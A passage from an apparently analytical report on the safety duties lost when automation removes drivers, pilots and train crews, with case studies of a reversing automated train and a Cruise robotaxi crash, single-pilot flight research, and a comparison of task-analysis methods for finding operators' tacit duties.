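This explains why the train set off backwards, but not why it kept going. The detector's maker had based it on ordinary trains, where it was meant to catch a train slipping back as it starts on a slope, and regarded it as a secondary function. That is reasonable on a staffed train, because the driver would catch any other backward movement. In *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, Ishida and Yamamoto (2022) similarly consider the motor control system, which was modelled on earlier trains with drivers, a fundamental cause. Ishida was a member of the board that investigated the accident. The board found that the designers had not sufficiently studied how protecting an unstaffed train differs from protecting a staffed one.

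The accident therefore meets the test, with some doubt about the first part, but it was also a design fault. The distinction matters for the remedy because protecting the wire deals with only one cause of a missing signal. The company did protect the wire, but it also changed the software so that the emergency brake comes on whenever the train moves without a direction signal, whatever the cause. A machine now performs that part of the driver's duty.

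The crews left in 1994, but the trains that could reverse in this way entered service only in 2011. For 17 years the design of the older trains prevented this hazard, so the missing duty did no harm. A review at the time of automation could have examined the older trains thoroughly and found no problem. To find the hazard, someone would have had to repeat the review when the company bought the new trains.

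### The robotaxi that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Nobody was in the robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from the reports that Cruise commissioned:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
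|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian crossed, but the software did not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane; braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software ordered the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software registered a side impact |
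| 1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over to the side of the road |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was already moving |
| 5.8 | Slipping wheels triggered a mode that slowed the car to a halt |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car's body blocked its laser sensors' view close to the ground, but a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and one wheel spun because she was holding the car back. The brakes worked, but as on the Seaside Line, recognition was missing. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them or connect them with the pedestrian it had just lost track of. Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the technical cause, accepted that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven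 on without finding out what.

It is less clear that Cruise had dropped a duty, because the robotaxi had a subsystem for deciding whether to stay in place or move out of traffic after a collision. Drivers normally stop and look after hitting someone, though the driver of the Nissan fled, and the hazard remains without a driver. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because this subsystem could make the car pull over when it should not, and said that the updated version would have kept the car still on 2 October.

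This is strong evidence for an ordinary defect. Somebody had identified the problem of what to do after a collision and given it to a machine, which then had the wrong information. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's findings that the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. The designers had also deliberately chosen to make the car pull over, to reduce the risk of a further crash. Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking the streets influenced that choice.

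The accident fails the third part of the test because Cruise had automated a version of the driver's duty, but badly. Before the accident, a driver would have described that duty as staying put after hitting something until you know what it was. The accident would fit if the duty were described more narrowly, as checking that nobody is under the car before it moves. No function did that, and there is no sign that anyone chose to leave it out. But the narrower description is less fair, because almost any machine failure becomes a dropped duty if one describes the duty in enough detail after the event.

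The duty to react when another driver is about to hit a pedestrian comes closer to passing. A driver in the next lane may slow down before knowing where the pedestrian will end up. The robotaxi had no equivalent response, because its software did not account for collisions between other road users. Cruise staff afterwards called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that nobody had weighed the risk and accepted it. The evidence is weakest on the first condition, that drivers regularly react this way, because Koopman says only that at least some would have braked or swerved. A driving simulator study could settle the question fairly cheaply.

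### The substitution myth

Replacing a person changes the work itself, including the tasks of the people who remain. The five outcomes can be misleading if they suggest that a job is a list of items that designers can hand over one by one while everything else stays the same. Human factors researchers such as David Woods and Nadine Sarter call this assumption the substitution myth. An early example of the approach they criticise is a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which compared what people and machines each do better. Designers could use it to give each task to the better performer.

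This happens even with a duty that machines perform very well. Equipment that enforces speed limits is more reliable than a driver watching a speedometer, but an unintended effect on the Cambrian line seems to have been that drivers relied less on the weekly notice of speed restrictions.

Removing the crew from the Seaside Line also left nobody on board to help after a crash. Station staff reached the passengers about three minutes after the collision. The platform gates had removed one duty, but they gave staff a new one because the train had stopped out of line with them. Staff had to open the gate meant for the fourth car to let people out of the first. There were also too few staff to keep track of the injured, so the company has since prepared cards with a contact address to give to passengers after an accident. Comparing how well a driver and a machine drive would not have revealed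 any of these problems.

A car driver who stops after a collision can likewise look under the car, call an ambulance and answer the firefighters' questions. In San Francisco these tasks did not fall to one person. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although remote staff had seen and heard the impact. A bystander called about two minutes after the collision. When firefighters arrived, they had to use the car's communication system to ask somebody in Arizona to keep it still. If Cruise had never given its remote staff the task of calling for help, the failure to call is a better example of a dropped duty than the dragging is.

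*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and safety bodies. Participants named the changing role of people as a key challenge in showing that autonomous robots are safe, and wanted safety cases to account for the absence of human oversight. A designer therefore needs two lists, one of the duties the operator performed and one of the duties that exist only because the operator has gone.

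## Duties passed to remaining crew, remote staff and the public

When automation passes a duty to another person, that person has to perceive the sign of trouble, recognise it and act in time. The new holder may be a crew member who is asleep, a remote operator busy with forty other vehicles or a passer-by on the pavement. The handover may therefore be less safe than it seems, even though someone is still responsible for the duty.

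### What automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but people are still left with the tasks that designers do not know how to automate. These usually include watching the equipment for rare faults and taking over when one occurs, which may be harder than the original job.

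The people who remain also get less practice. A skilled plant operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few adjustments. After a year of only watching, the same operator is likely to overcorrect and make the temperature swing back and forth. Operators lose track of the current state of the process even faster. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds has to decide what to do without that preparation.

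Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants depended on people who had learned by doing the work manually, and that their successors would not have this experience. Simulators can replace some of it. A very reliable system may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely get to practise on the system itself.

### The second pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot should fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules now require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. One of them may already nap for up to 45 minutes, but under the proposal a pilot could fly alone for two and a half hours. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty.

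EASA's *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* sorts scenarios by what the crew has to do: coordinate the flight, control the aircraft's movement, manage its path and deal with contingencies. The plan was to give each event in a scenario a probability and calculate how often each outcome would occur. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, instead compare one pilot with two qualitatively, across 25 scenarios from a routine radio call to a fire. For several scenarios, they could not estimate how well new cockpit systems would support the lone pilot because the manufacturers had not provided details.

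The second pilot's most common contribution was cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, had nine crews each fly two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger fell ill off Portugal and got worse, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland. The first officer was alone when the trouble began and called the captain, who returned about two minutes later. For 15 minutes after the call, to allow time to wake up fully, the captain could look at the displays and listen but was not supposed to act or join in decisions.

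In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. In four of those eight, the first choice of airport later had to be corrected. One first officer chose Lisbon, although a notice had closed one landing direction, which would have meant landing with a strong tailwind. The first officer realised this while explaining the decision to the captain, which suggests that a second pilot can help just by listening.

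Waiting for the captain also took one flight farther from the British airports, because the first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the captain was back on duty. Most captains found it hard to sit and watch, and in more than half of the flights the captain started helping before the 15 minutes were up.

The experiment shows how a lone pilot can go wrong better than it shows how often. No crew flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so nobody knows how many of the four airport choices a normal crew would also have had to correct. All nine first officers handled the hydraulic failure correctly, although one accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several pilots said the A350 made the work easy and that an older Airbus would have been much harder. The captains had also been awake beforehand, some of them waiting in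 a coffee bar.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested pilots who had slept. They wanted ten crews but could recruit only five, who arrived at the simulator at 3 a.m. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire well after the rest period had ended. Both groups dealt with it equally fast, but with so few crews, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. One of the three newly woken pilots felt unfit to act, so the captain did all the work alone.

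### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

The second pilot also takes over when the first can no longer fly. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all with a single pilot on board. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because accident records probably leave out lone pilots who felt ill but landed safely.

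Medical problems incapacitate airline pilots in flight less than once in two million flight hours, but milder problems seem to be far more common. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, analysed survey answers from 6,300 pilots, of whom 4,161 described a type of incapacitation or impairment they had seen or experienced. They mentioned fatigue most often (39%), followed by stomach upsets (28%). From the same survey, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck estimate that pilots notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. This figure is rough because it relies on memory and the survey did not define "subtle". Even if it is ten times too high, noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague is a regular part of the job.

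Several people and devices could take over this duty, but none of them matches the colleague in the next seat:

| Who or what | Can they perceive it? | Can they recognise it? | Can they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pilot in the cockpit | Yes, all the time | Usually; it took 90 seconds on average in a 1971 simulator study | Yes, at once |
| Cabin crew looking in every 15 minutes | Only during a visit | A collapse, but perhaps not confusion | They can wake the resting pilot |
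| Cameras and eye trackers | Yes, if light and glasses allow | Some signs of drowsiness | They can sound an alarm |
| A monitor of the pilot's use of the controls | Poorly, because pilots do little during the cruise | Long inactivity or illogical inputs | It can sound an alarm |
| Resting pilot | Not while asleep | Less well for up to 35 minutes after waking | Only after reaching the controls |

If cabin crew checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, a sudden collapse would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a second pilot. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew to make these checks. The autopilot could keep the aircraft steady in the meantime, but some emergencies leave no time for a handover. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds. A resting pilot would have to wake up, understand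 what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

Some of what the second pilot provides is too ordinary to appear in a list of flying tasks. Zon and Roelen point out that healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the time one pilot is planned to spend alone. With two pilots awake, either can leave for a few minutes. The second pilot also provides company. In the simulator where pilots could sleep, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

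The study concludes that equivalent safety cannot currently be demonstrated, which is different from showing that the proposal is less safe. EASA limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs and to what the research covered, and better monitoring could change it. But the proposal was to match the safety of two pilots, so its supporters have to provide the evidence, including the details that the manufacturers withheld. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, and the study does not support such a general claim.

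EASA now wants to try the new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots first. This order is sensible if someone records each time the second pilot catches something the technology missed. The agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

### Controllers and remote drivers

Work can move to a control room even when the person at the controls stays. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of a railway where every train drives itself at GoA2, with a driver still in the cab. Twenty-six staff took part: seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set the routes) and six network controllers (who replan trains over a wider area). They worked on a simulated line past Schiphol airport, first with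 today's trains and then with automatic ones. In one scenario, several trains ran six to ten minutes late. In the other, the police held a train at the airport and a set of points failed elsewhere.

Participants rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Late trains, today | Late trains, automatic | Disruption, today | Disruption, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
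| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant only in the scenario with late trains. Dutch traffic controllers now deal with a late train by changing when its route is set, without changing the timetable. An automatic train follows the planned times, so the network controllers had to change the timetable itself, which caused the increase. The traffic controllers also mentioned errors in the existing timetable, such as a plan for 100 km/h when the train assigned to the route is only allowed to do 80. A human driver drives at 80 and arrives late, but they wondered what an automatic train would do with such a plan.

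The result is provisional. The software was unfinished and had no tool for detecting conflicts between trains; such a tool would have saved the controllers some work. Many of the controllers did not know the area, and the simulator had faults. But everyone did the automatic runs second and found them easier because they already knew the scenarios, so the study may have underestimated the extra work. The simulation also could not include a serious incident, when a control room would have to take on most of a missing driver's duties.

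The drivers, by contrast, expected boredom, less attention and a loss of skill, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. Some also wanted the display to show what the system was about to do, such as when it would start braking, because they could still be blamed for its mistakes.

Railways are also trying out remote drivers. In demonstrations by the Dutch and Swiss national railways, NS and SBB, staff remotely moved and parked trains in yards. Yards are a good place to start because trains there are slow, usually empty, and can stop if the connection fails. A remote driver can brake, and so keeps most of the ability to act, but has more difficulty detecting problems. Cameras do not transmit the jolt of a damaged rail or the smell of an overheated brake, so detecting these remotely requires additional sensors.

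The same difficulty may spread to air traffic control. One project in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, expects single-pilot flying to change controllers' responsibilities. A controller who has to help a struggling pilot is still responsible for every other aircraft in the sector.

Passengers seem aware of what they would lose without staff on board. Dressler and colleagues surveyed 519 people in Europe, and only 7% chose a train without staff as the most acceptable option, compared with 47% for a driverless train with an attendant. Earlier studies found that people feared having to deal with an assault or illness alone. Such surveys measure expectations rather than danger, but train staff do have a duty to help in these situations.

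### Firefighters, passengers and passers-by

Robotaxis have passed some of a driver's duties to people who never agreed to them. One of the smallest is closing the door. A taxi driver gets out and shuts a door that a passenger left open, but a robotaxi has to wait for somebody to do it. In early 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, confirmed that it was paying delivery couriers in Atlanta to close car doors. This is reasonable, since the courier can see the door, knows what to do and gets paid for it.

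A taxi driver can try to wake a sleeping passenger by speaking loudly or tapping them on the shoulder. Remote staff can see on a camera that someone is not responding, but may not be able to tell sleep from an overdose. In early 2023 San Francisco's transport authorities complained to the state regulator that Cruise's staff had called the emergency services to passengers who turned out to be asleep. Calling for help was probably right given what the staff could see, but it meant that fire crews had to make a check that a driver could have made.

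A human driver who is blocking firefighters usually moves when one of them shouts or waves. Moving a driverless car can mean contacting the company that operates it while a building is burning. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work.

Remote help is least available when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many requests came in together that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

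A staffing level that suits separate problems can fail when the problems share a cause, as with the alarms at Milford Haven. Suppose one remote worker looks after 40 cars, and each car needs a minute of help once an hour. The worker is busy for 40 minutes in every hour. If a power cut means each car needs help every ten minutes, 240 minutes of work arrive each hour, and the queue grows until the company adds staff or the requests stop. Human drivers would each have decided for themselves what to do at a junction where the lights were out.

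A California law that took effect in July 2026 is meant to help emergency services deal with driverless cars. Companies must provide an emergency telephone line and fit each car with a device for two-way voice communication. Emergency officials can also send a message closing an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The law also lets police report traffic violations to the company. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno had stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. These measures should help, but a firefighter still has to notice the car and send the message, which takes attention away from the emergency.

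### Who inherits a driver's legal duties

Britain has worked out in some detail who should take over drivers' legal duties. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022. Parliament adopted much of what they proposed in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027.

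The scheme separates driving from a driver's other duties. While an authorised car drives itself, the company behind the technology is responsible for how it drives. Someone in the car who could take over is the "user-in-charge", and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as running a red light while the car is driving. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance, the security of the load and children's seat belts, and must take over if the car signals them to in good time.

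The Law Commissions considered whether this person should also react to problems that the car has not alerted them to. They concluded that the law should not rely on them to do so, because someone who is legally reading a book may not notice that a tyre is losing air or that the road ahead is flooded. The car therefore has to detect such problems itself.

If a car carries only passengers, a licensed company takes general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The Act leaves most of the details to regulations, and some duties do not transfer easily. British drivers, for example, must make sure that passengers under 14 wear seat belts. Remote staff might see on a camera that a child has undone a belt, and could speak to the child or stop the car, but they could not fasten the belt. An adult in the next seat could, but the law puts the duty on the driver.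 The Law Commissions identified this problem in their first consultation in 2018, along with the problems of who would obey police directions and who would carry out a driver's duties after an accident.

After a collision that injures someone, a British driver must stop and give a name and address. A company can arrange for a car to do the equivalent. But no British statute requires the driver to help the injured person. Most drivers would presumably help anyway, and the Highway Code advises people to make sure that someone calls for help, but the Act cannot transfer a legal duty that does not exist. Unless the regulations add one, a company could perform every legal duty it inherited from the driver and still leave passers-by to help the injured person.

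## Finding an operator's duties by task analysis

A company has to list a driver's duties before it can pass them to a machine or another person. The rule book and the safety case supply most of the assigned duties. Analysts have to find the tacit ones by studying the work itself, and skilled people often describe their own work incompletely. Task analysis is a group of methods for breaking a job down to see what it involves. Analysts developed most of these methods to train people or design controls, but can also use them to look for duties that automation might drop.

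One short task is enough to compare five such methods. A metro train stands at an underground platform without screen doors. In 30 seconds, the driver closes the doors, looks at camera images of the platform and starts the train. The doors have obstacle detection, and an interlock blocks power until they have closed. The company wants to run the line without staff on board, so it needs to know everything the driver does in that time.

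### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett and Keith Duncan developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s, mainly for industrial training. The analyst starts with a goal, divides it into sub-tasks, and keeps dividing until more detail would not help. A common rule is to stop when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is low enough to accept. Each level also has a plan, which gives the order of the sub-tasks and the conditions for doing them. For the goal "leave the station safely and on time", the result might be:

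- 1: Decide that passengers have finished getting on and off.
- 2: Close the doors.
- 3: Confirm that the train can leave.
  - 3.1: Check the interlock light.
  - 3.2: Look for anyone caught in the doors.
  - 3.3: Check the signal.
- 4: Start the train.
- Plan: do 1 to 4 in order, but if anyone is caught, reopen the doors and go back to 1.

An analyst can write most of a task analysis from the rule book and then correct it by riding with a few drivers. The method covers assigned duties well and makes it easy to compare a job before and after automation. Sun, Boy and colleagues (2023), in *PRODEC-Based Task Analysis for the Design of Semi-Automated Trains*, compared French drivers' tasks at GoA1 and GoA2 to look for gaps in the design. Dressler and colleagues report a Swedish desk study of the same change, which found that the driver's job shifts towards monitoring.

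The analysis is weak on items like number 1, "decide that passengers have finished". A designer could easily replace this decision with a timer, but a timer would not wait for a man struggling with a pushchair, as a driver does. The hierarchy also omits anything that does not serve the goal at the top, such as reporting a door that has started to close slowly, because the report does not help this train leave.

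### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice and how they decide. A hierarchical analysis can provide the framework, as it did for the interviews in *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, a study of how clinicians place a breathing tube. For each step, the researchers asked about the goal, what novices find hard, and what experts see or feel when the instrument is in the right position. A metro driver could answer similar questions about the platform images.

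The critical decision method, which a guide by Global Cognition credits to Beth Crandall, Gary Klein and colleagues, uses real incidents. The interviewer asks an experienced person for an occasion when their judgement mattered, and goes through it several times:

1. The person tells the story without interruption.
2. Together they build a timeline and mark each point where the person could have acted differently.
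3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the person saw or heard, what they expected to happen and what else they considered.
4. The interviewer changes some details, and asks whether a new driver would have noticed, or whether a crowd would have hidden the sign.

A metro driver might describe a woman who banged on the side of the train after the doors had closed. Nobody was caught, and the interlock light was on. But she was looking through a window, not at the doors, so the driver realised that her child was still inside and reopened the doors. The rule book mentions only people caught in the doors, so responding to a separated child may be a tacit duty. To find out, the analyst would ask other drivers separately about the same situation. The analyst also learns from the interview that the driver relied on where the woman was looking, which a designer would need to know to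 automate the response.

The method is popular in medicine. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found it in 23 of 35 studies of expert decision-making. Its drawback is that people remember dramatic incidents, so few drivers would choose to talk about a slow door. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, instead asked experts to reflect on charts of busy but ordinary situations. A railway could do the same with a chart of a rush-hour stop.

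The interviews may not require a psychologist. Militello (2026) describes simplified methods, first published in 1998, for practitioners who have not studied the field.

### Core-task analysis

Norros (2004), in *Acting under uncertainty*, developed core-task analysis from studies of factories, nuclear power plants, anaesthesia and ship navigation. The core task consists of the aims of the work and whatever is critical to achieving them, which people have to take into account in everything they do. The analyst first asks what the work must achieve and what makes that difficult, such as situations that change quickly, parts of a situation that affect one another, or incomplete knowledge of what is going on. The analyst then watches people at work, asks for their reasons and compares what they do with what the work demands. The Helsinki researchers used this method to find the metro drivers'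 hidden roles.

The goals of the work at the metro platform are to move passengers safely, keep trains evenly spaced and keep the train fit for service. A door can wear for weeks between inspections, so the analyst would ask who notices the wear. It may be a driver who sees the interlock light come on a little later at every stop, finds the door causing the delay and tells the depot. The hierarchical analysis omits this duty because it started from a narrower goal.

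Norros also found that expertise does not simply grow with experience. Some people keep interpreting each situation afresh, while others develop habits that mostly confirm what they already expect. A railway that studies only its longest-serving drivers may therefore miss some of the best practice. Task analysis also depends on the analyst's judgement of what the work demands, so two teams may reach different answers.

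### STPA: the operator as a controller

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an operator as a controller who gives commands, receives feedback and acts on a belief about the state of the system. Analysts first name the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, including the feedback. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally what could cause somebody to give it. For the command to start the train, they might write:

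| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The train stays at a platform that is filling with smoke |
| Somebody gives it when they should not | The train starts with a passenger's hand in the doors |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver checks the platform, waits 40 seconds for a signal, then starts without looking again |
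| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The driver keeps accelerating after people on the platform start shouting |

When the start is delayed, the operator must look at the platform again after the wait, a duty that the hierarchical analysis missed. That analysis even makes failing to look again more likely, because it puts the signal check after the look at the platform.

When the analysts look for causes, they may also ask what happens if a camera image freezes. The driver would then believe that the platform was clear, much as the Cambrian signallers believed that their speed restrictions were in force. But a driver may notice that nobody in the picture is moving, and get out to look. The analysts can also ask how the replacement software would detect that the image was old.

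STPA depends on the hazards that analysts name at the start. If they list only people caught by the train, they will probably miss the separated child, because every command was correct. The method also shows what somebody must do to keep the system safe, but not whether drivers do it. The analysts would still have to watch or question drivers to establish that "look again" is a tacit duty.

### FRAM: how everyday variation combines

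The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel developed, starts from work that goes well. The analyst describes each activity by six aspects. For the driver's look at the platform, these might be:

- Input, which starts the activity: the interlock light comes on.
- Output, which it produces: a decision to start or wait.
- Precondition, which must hold beforehand: the cameras work.
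- Resource, which it needs: the driver's attention.
- Control, which guides it: the rule book.
- Time, which limits it: the seconds left in the timetable.

The analyst then considers how each activity normally varies, links the activities wherever the output of one affects another, and looks at how the variations combine. Suppose a train is three minutes late. More people are waiting, boarding takes longer, and some passengers push in as the alarm sounds. The camera images are most crowded when the driver feels the greatest pressure to leave. Each delay makes the next step harder, even though nothing has failed. A driver can break this chain by waiting for a gap in the crowd before closing the doors, even though the train gets later, but an automatic train that always closes its doors after 25 seconds would not.

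Grabbe (2024), in *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, used FRAM to compare how human and automated drivers overtake, and assessed the model's reliability and validity. Grabbe considers the method promising, but leaves for future research how industry could use it on a large scale. Size is an obvious problem, since a model with 20 activities has 120 aspects to describe, as well as the links.

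### Comparing the five methods

The table gives a rough judgement of which duties competent analysts would find if they used each method by itself:

| Duty | Hierarchical | Cognitive | Core-task | STPA | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See that nobody is caught in the doors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reopen the doors for a separated child | Unlikely | Yes | Perhaps | Only if they list the hazard | Perhaps |
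| Report a slow door | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes | Only if the diagram includes the depot | Perhaps |
| Look again after a delayed start | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Wait for a gap in the crowd | Unlikely | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |

The methods' findings separate neatly in this example because each tacit duty suits one method particularly well. In practice the findings would overlap more, and much would depend on the analysts. Every method finds the duty already in the rule book, but the methods differ in which tacit duties they find. A railway that cannot afford all five could start with a hierarchical analysis, use it to organise interviews, and then apply the STPA questions to each command.

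### How much experts leave out

Most of these methods rely at least partly on what people say about their work. Surgeons traditionally learn by watching and listening to other surgeons, so surgical researchers have measured how much experts leave out.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the films with the surgeons and asked about their decisions. From the interviews, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and 14 decisions, then checked how many the surgeons had mentioned while teaching. Even the most thorough surgeon explained how to do only half the steps.

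Two later studies looked at emergency procedures. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught how to open an airway through the neck, and the researchers compared their lessons with a list based partly on interviews with three other surgeons. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt into a leg artery.

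| Study | Actions left out | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | 39% to 54% | 57% to 75% |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* | 51% on average | 73% on average |
| Clark and colleagues, surgeons working from memory | Not given separately | Nearly 70% |

In the airway study, surgeons described 44% of the items on the list unprompted and 66% after the interviewer's questions. Three surgeons together would miss only about 4% if each missed a random 34%, but people probably stop being aware of the same routine steps, so their combined list is likely to omit more than that.

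These studies may even underestimate the omissions, because the reference lists also came from experts, and a step that nobody mentioned could not count as missing. The percentages do not transfer directly to closing train doors, which is much simpler than a colonoscopy. It is more useful to know that experts left out more decisions than actions in both studies that report the two separately. An automation project particularly needs the decisions, because they contain the signs that a machine would have to recognise.

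It is less clear how many people a railway should interview. Clark and colleagues got a more complete description from one surgeon in a structured interview than from nine surgeons without one, but that surgeon may have been better at explaining. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, a study of placing a tube in a large vein, combined one interview with a survey of 13 people. The resulting list had 29 steps, at least six more than published lists. The survey added no steps but supplied most of the 39 decision points. One careful interview may be enough to list the actions, but identifying the decisions takes more people.

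Sullivan and colleagues estimate that task analysis takes 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. At that rate, analyzing ten hours of drivers' expertise would take 300 to 350 hours, or about two months for one analyst. That is very little for a project to automate a metro line, though it is a lot for a training course.

### Comparing drivers' tasks with what they do

Observation can fill some of the gaps that interviews leave. Researchers working with SNCF, the French national railway, plan to put drivers in a simulator and compare their prescribed tasks with what they actually do. In PRODEC, the design method they use, each difference may point to something missing from the design.

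Sun, Sango and colleagues (2023) chose the situations for *Preliminary Safety-Critical Scenario Analysis of Semi-Automated Train Operation* by starting with 1,647 safety events on the French network from 2015 to 2022. The most common was passing a closed signal, with 174 cases, and passenger trains ran with open doors in 78. But drivers who discussed the results with the researchers said that stations were the hardest part of the job, because they have to stop at the right place, often in bad weather, and then open and close the doors at the right time. The researchers chose five existing training scenarios for manual driving and built five more for semi-automatic driving.

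Sun, Boy and colleagues (2024), in *Function Analysis for Human-Machine Teaming for Semi-Automated Trains*, add that drivers described situations with elements missing from the incident database. They had not yet done the simulator runs, so the study supports asking drivers which situations to test but does not show how far drivers' behaviour differs from the procedures.

A simulator can also reveal only the duties that its scenarios require. For example, no driver will report a slow door if all the simulated doors close at the same speed.

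### Deleting the driver from a failure analysis

Engineers can also start from the equipment and ask what would happen if each part failed with no driver on board. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend this for autonomy kits whose makers cannot recover the assumptions they inherited from the carmaker. The analyst lists the ways each function can fail, such as not acting, acting when it should not, or acting too early or too late, and writes down who would notice each failure and what they would do. The analyst then crosses out everything the driver does and checks which responses remain.

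If one door of the metro train will not close, the interlock correctly keeps the train at the platform. A driver would walk back, clear whatever was blocking the door or lock it out of use, and carry on. Without a driver, the train stays where it is, and the trains behind it may stop in the tunnel. Working through this case shows that the driver had a duty to free or isolate a faulty door, even though the interlock worked as designed.

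The driverless train analysis by Europe's Rail includes several less obvious duties. Somebody has to test the horn every day, unless sensors check it each time it sounds. If passengers have to leave a burning train in a tunnel, somebody has to tell them which way to walk to avoid the smoke and make sure the overhead line is dead. The analysis also includes a function that monitors the doors and the gap beside the platform, the closest equivalent to the driver's final check. The limit on dangerous failures of this function is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or SIL 2.

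This approach misses duties that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a train can carry a child away from a parent even when the doors, interlock and cameras all work. Europe's Rail acknowledges that its analysis covers only hazards caused by failures of the functions it examined, and wants a separate analysis that starts from how the railway operates.

### Using defect records

Fault logs, recalls and accident reports for comparable equipment can suggest failures that an analyst would not think of. The Helsinki metro, for instance, logged about one technical door fault a week. For each fault, the analyst should ask:

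- Who or what noticed it first?
- What was the sign?
- What did that person do before the repair?
- What would have happened on a train without staff?
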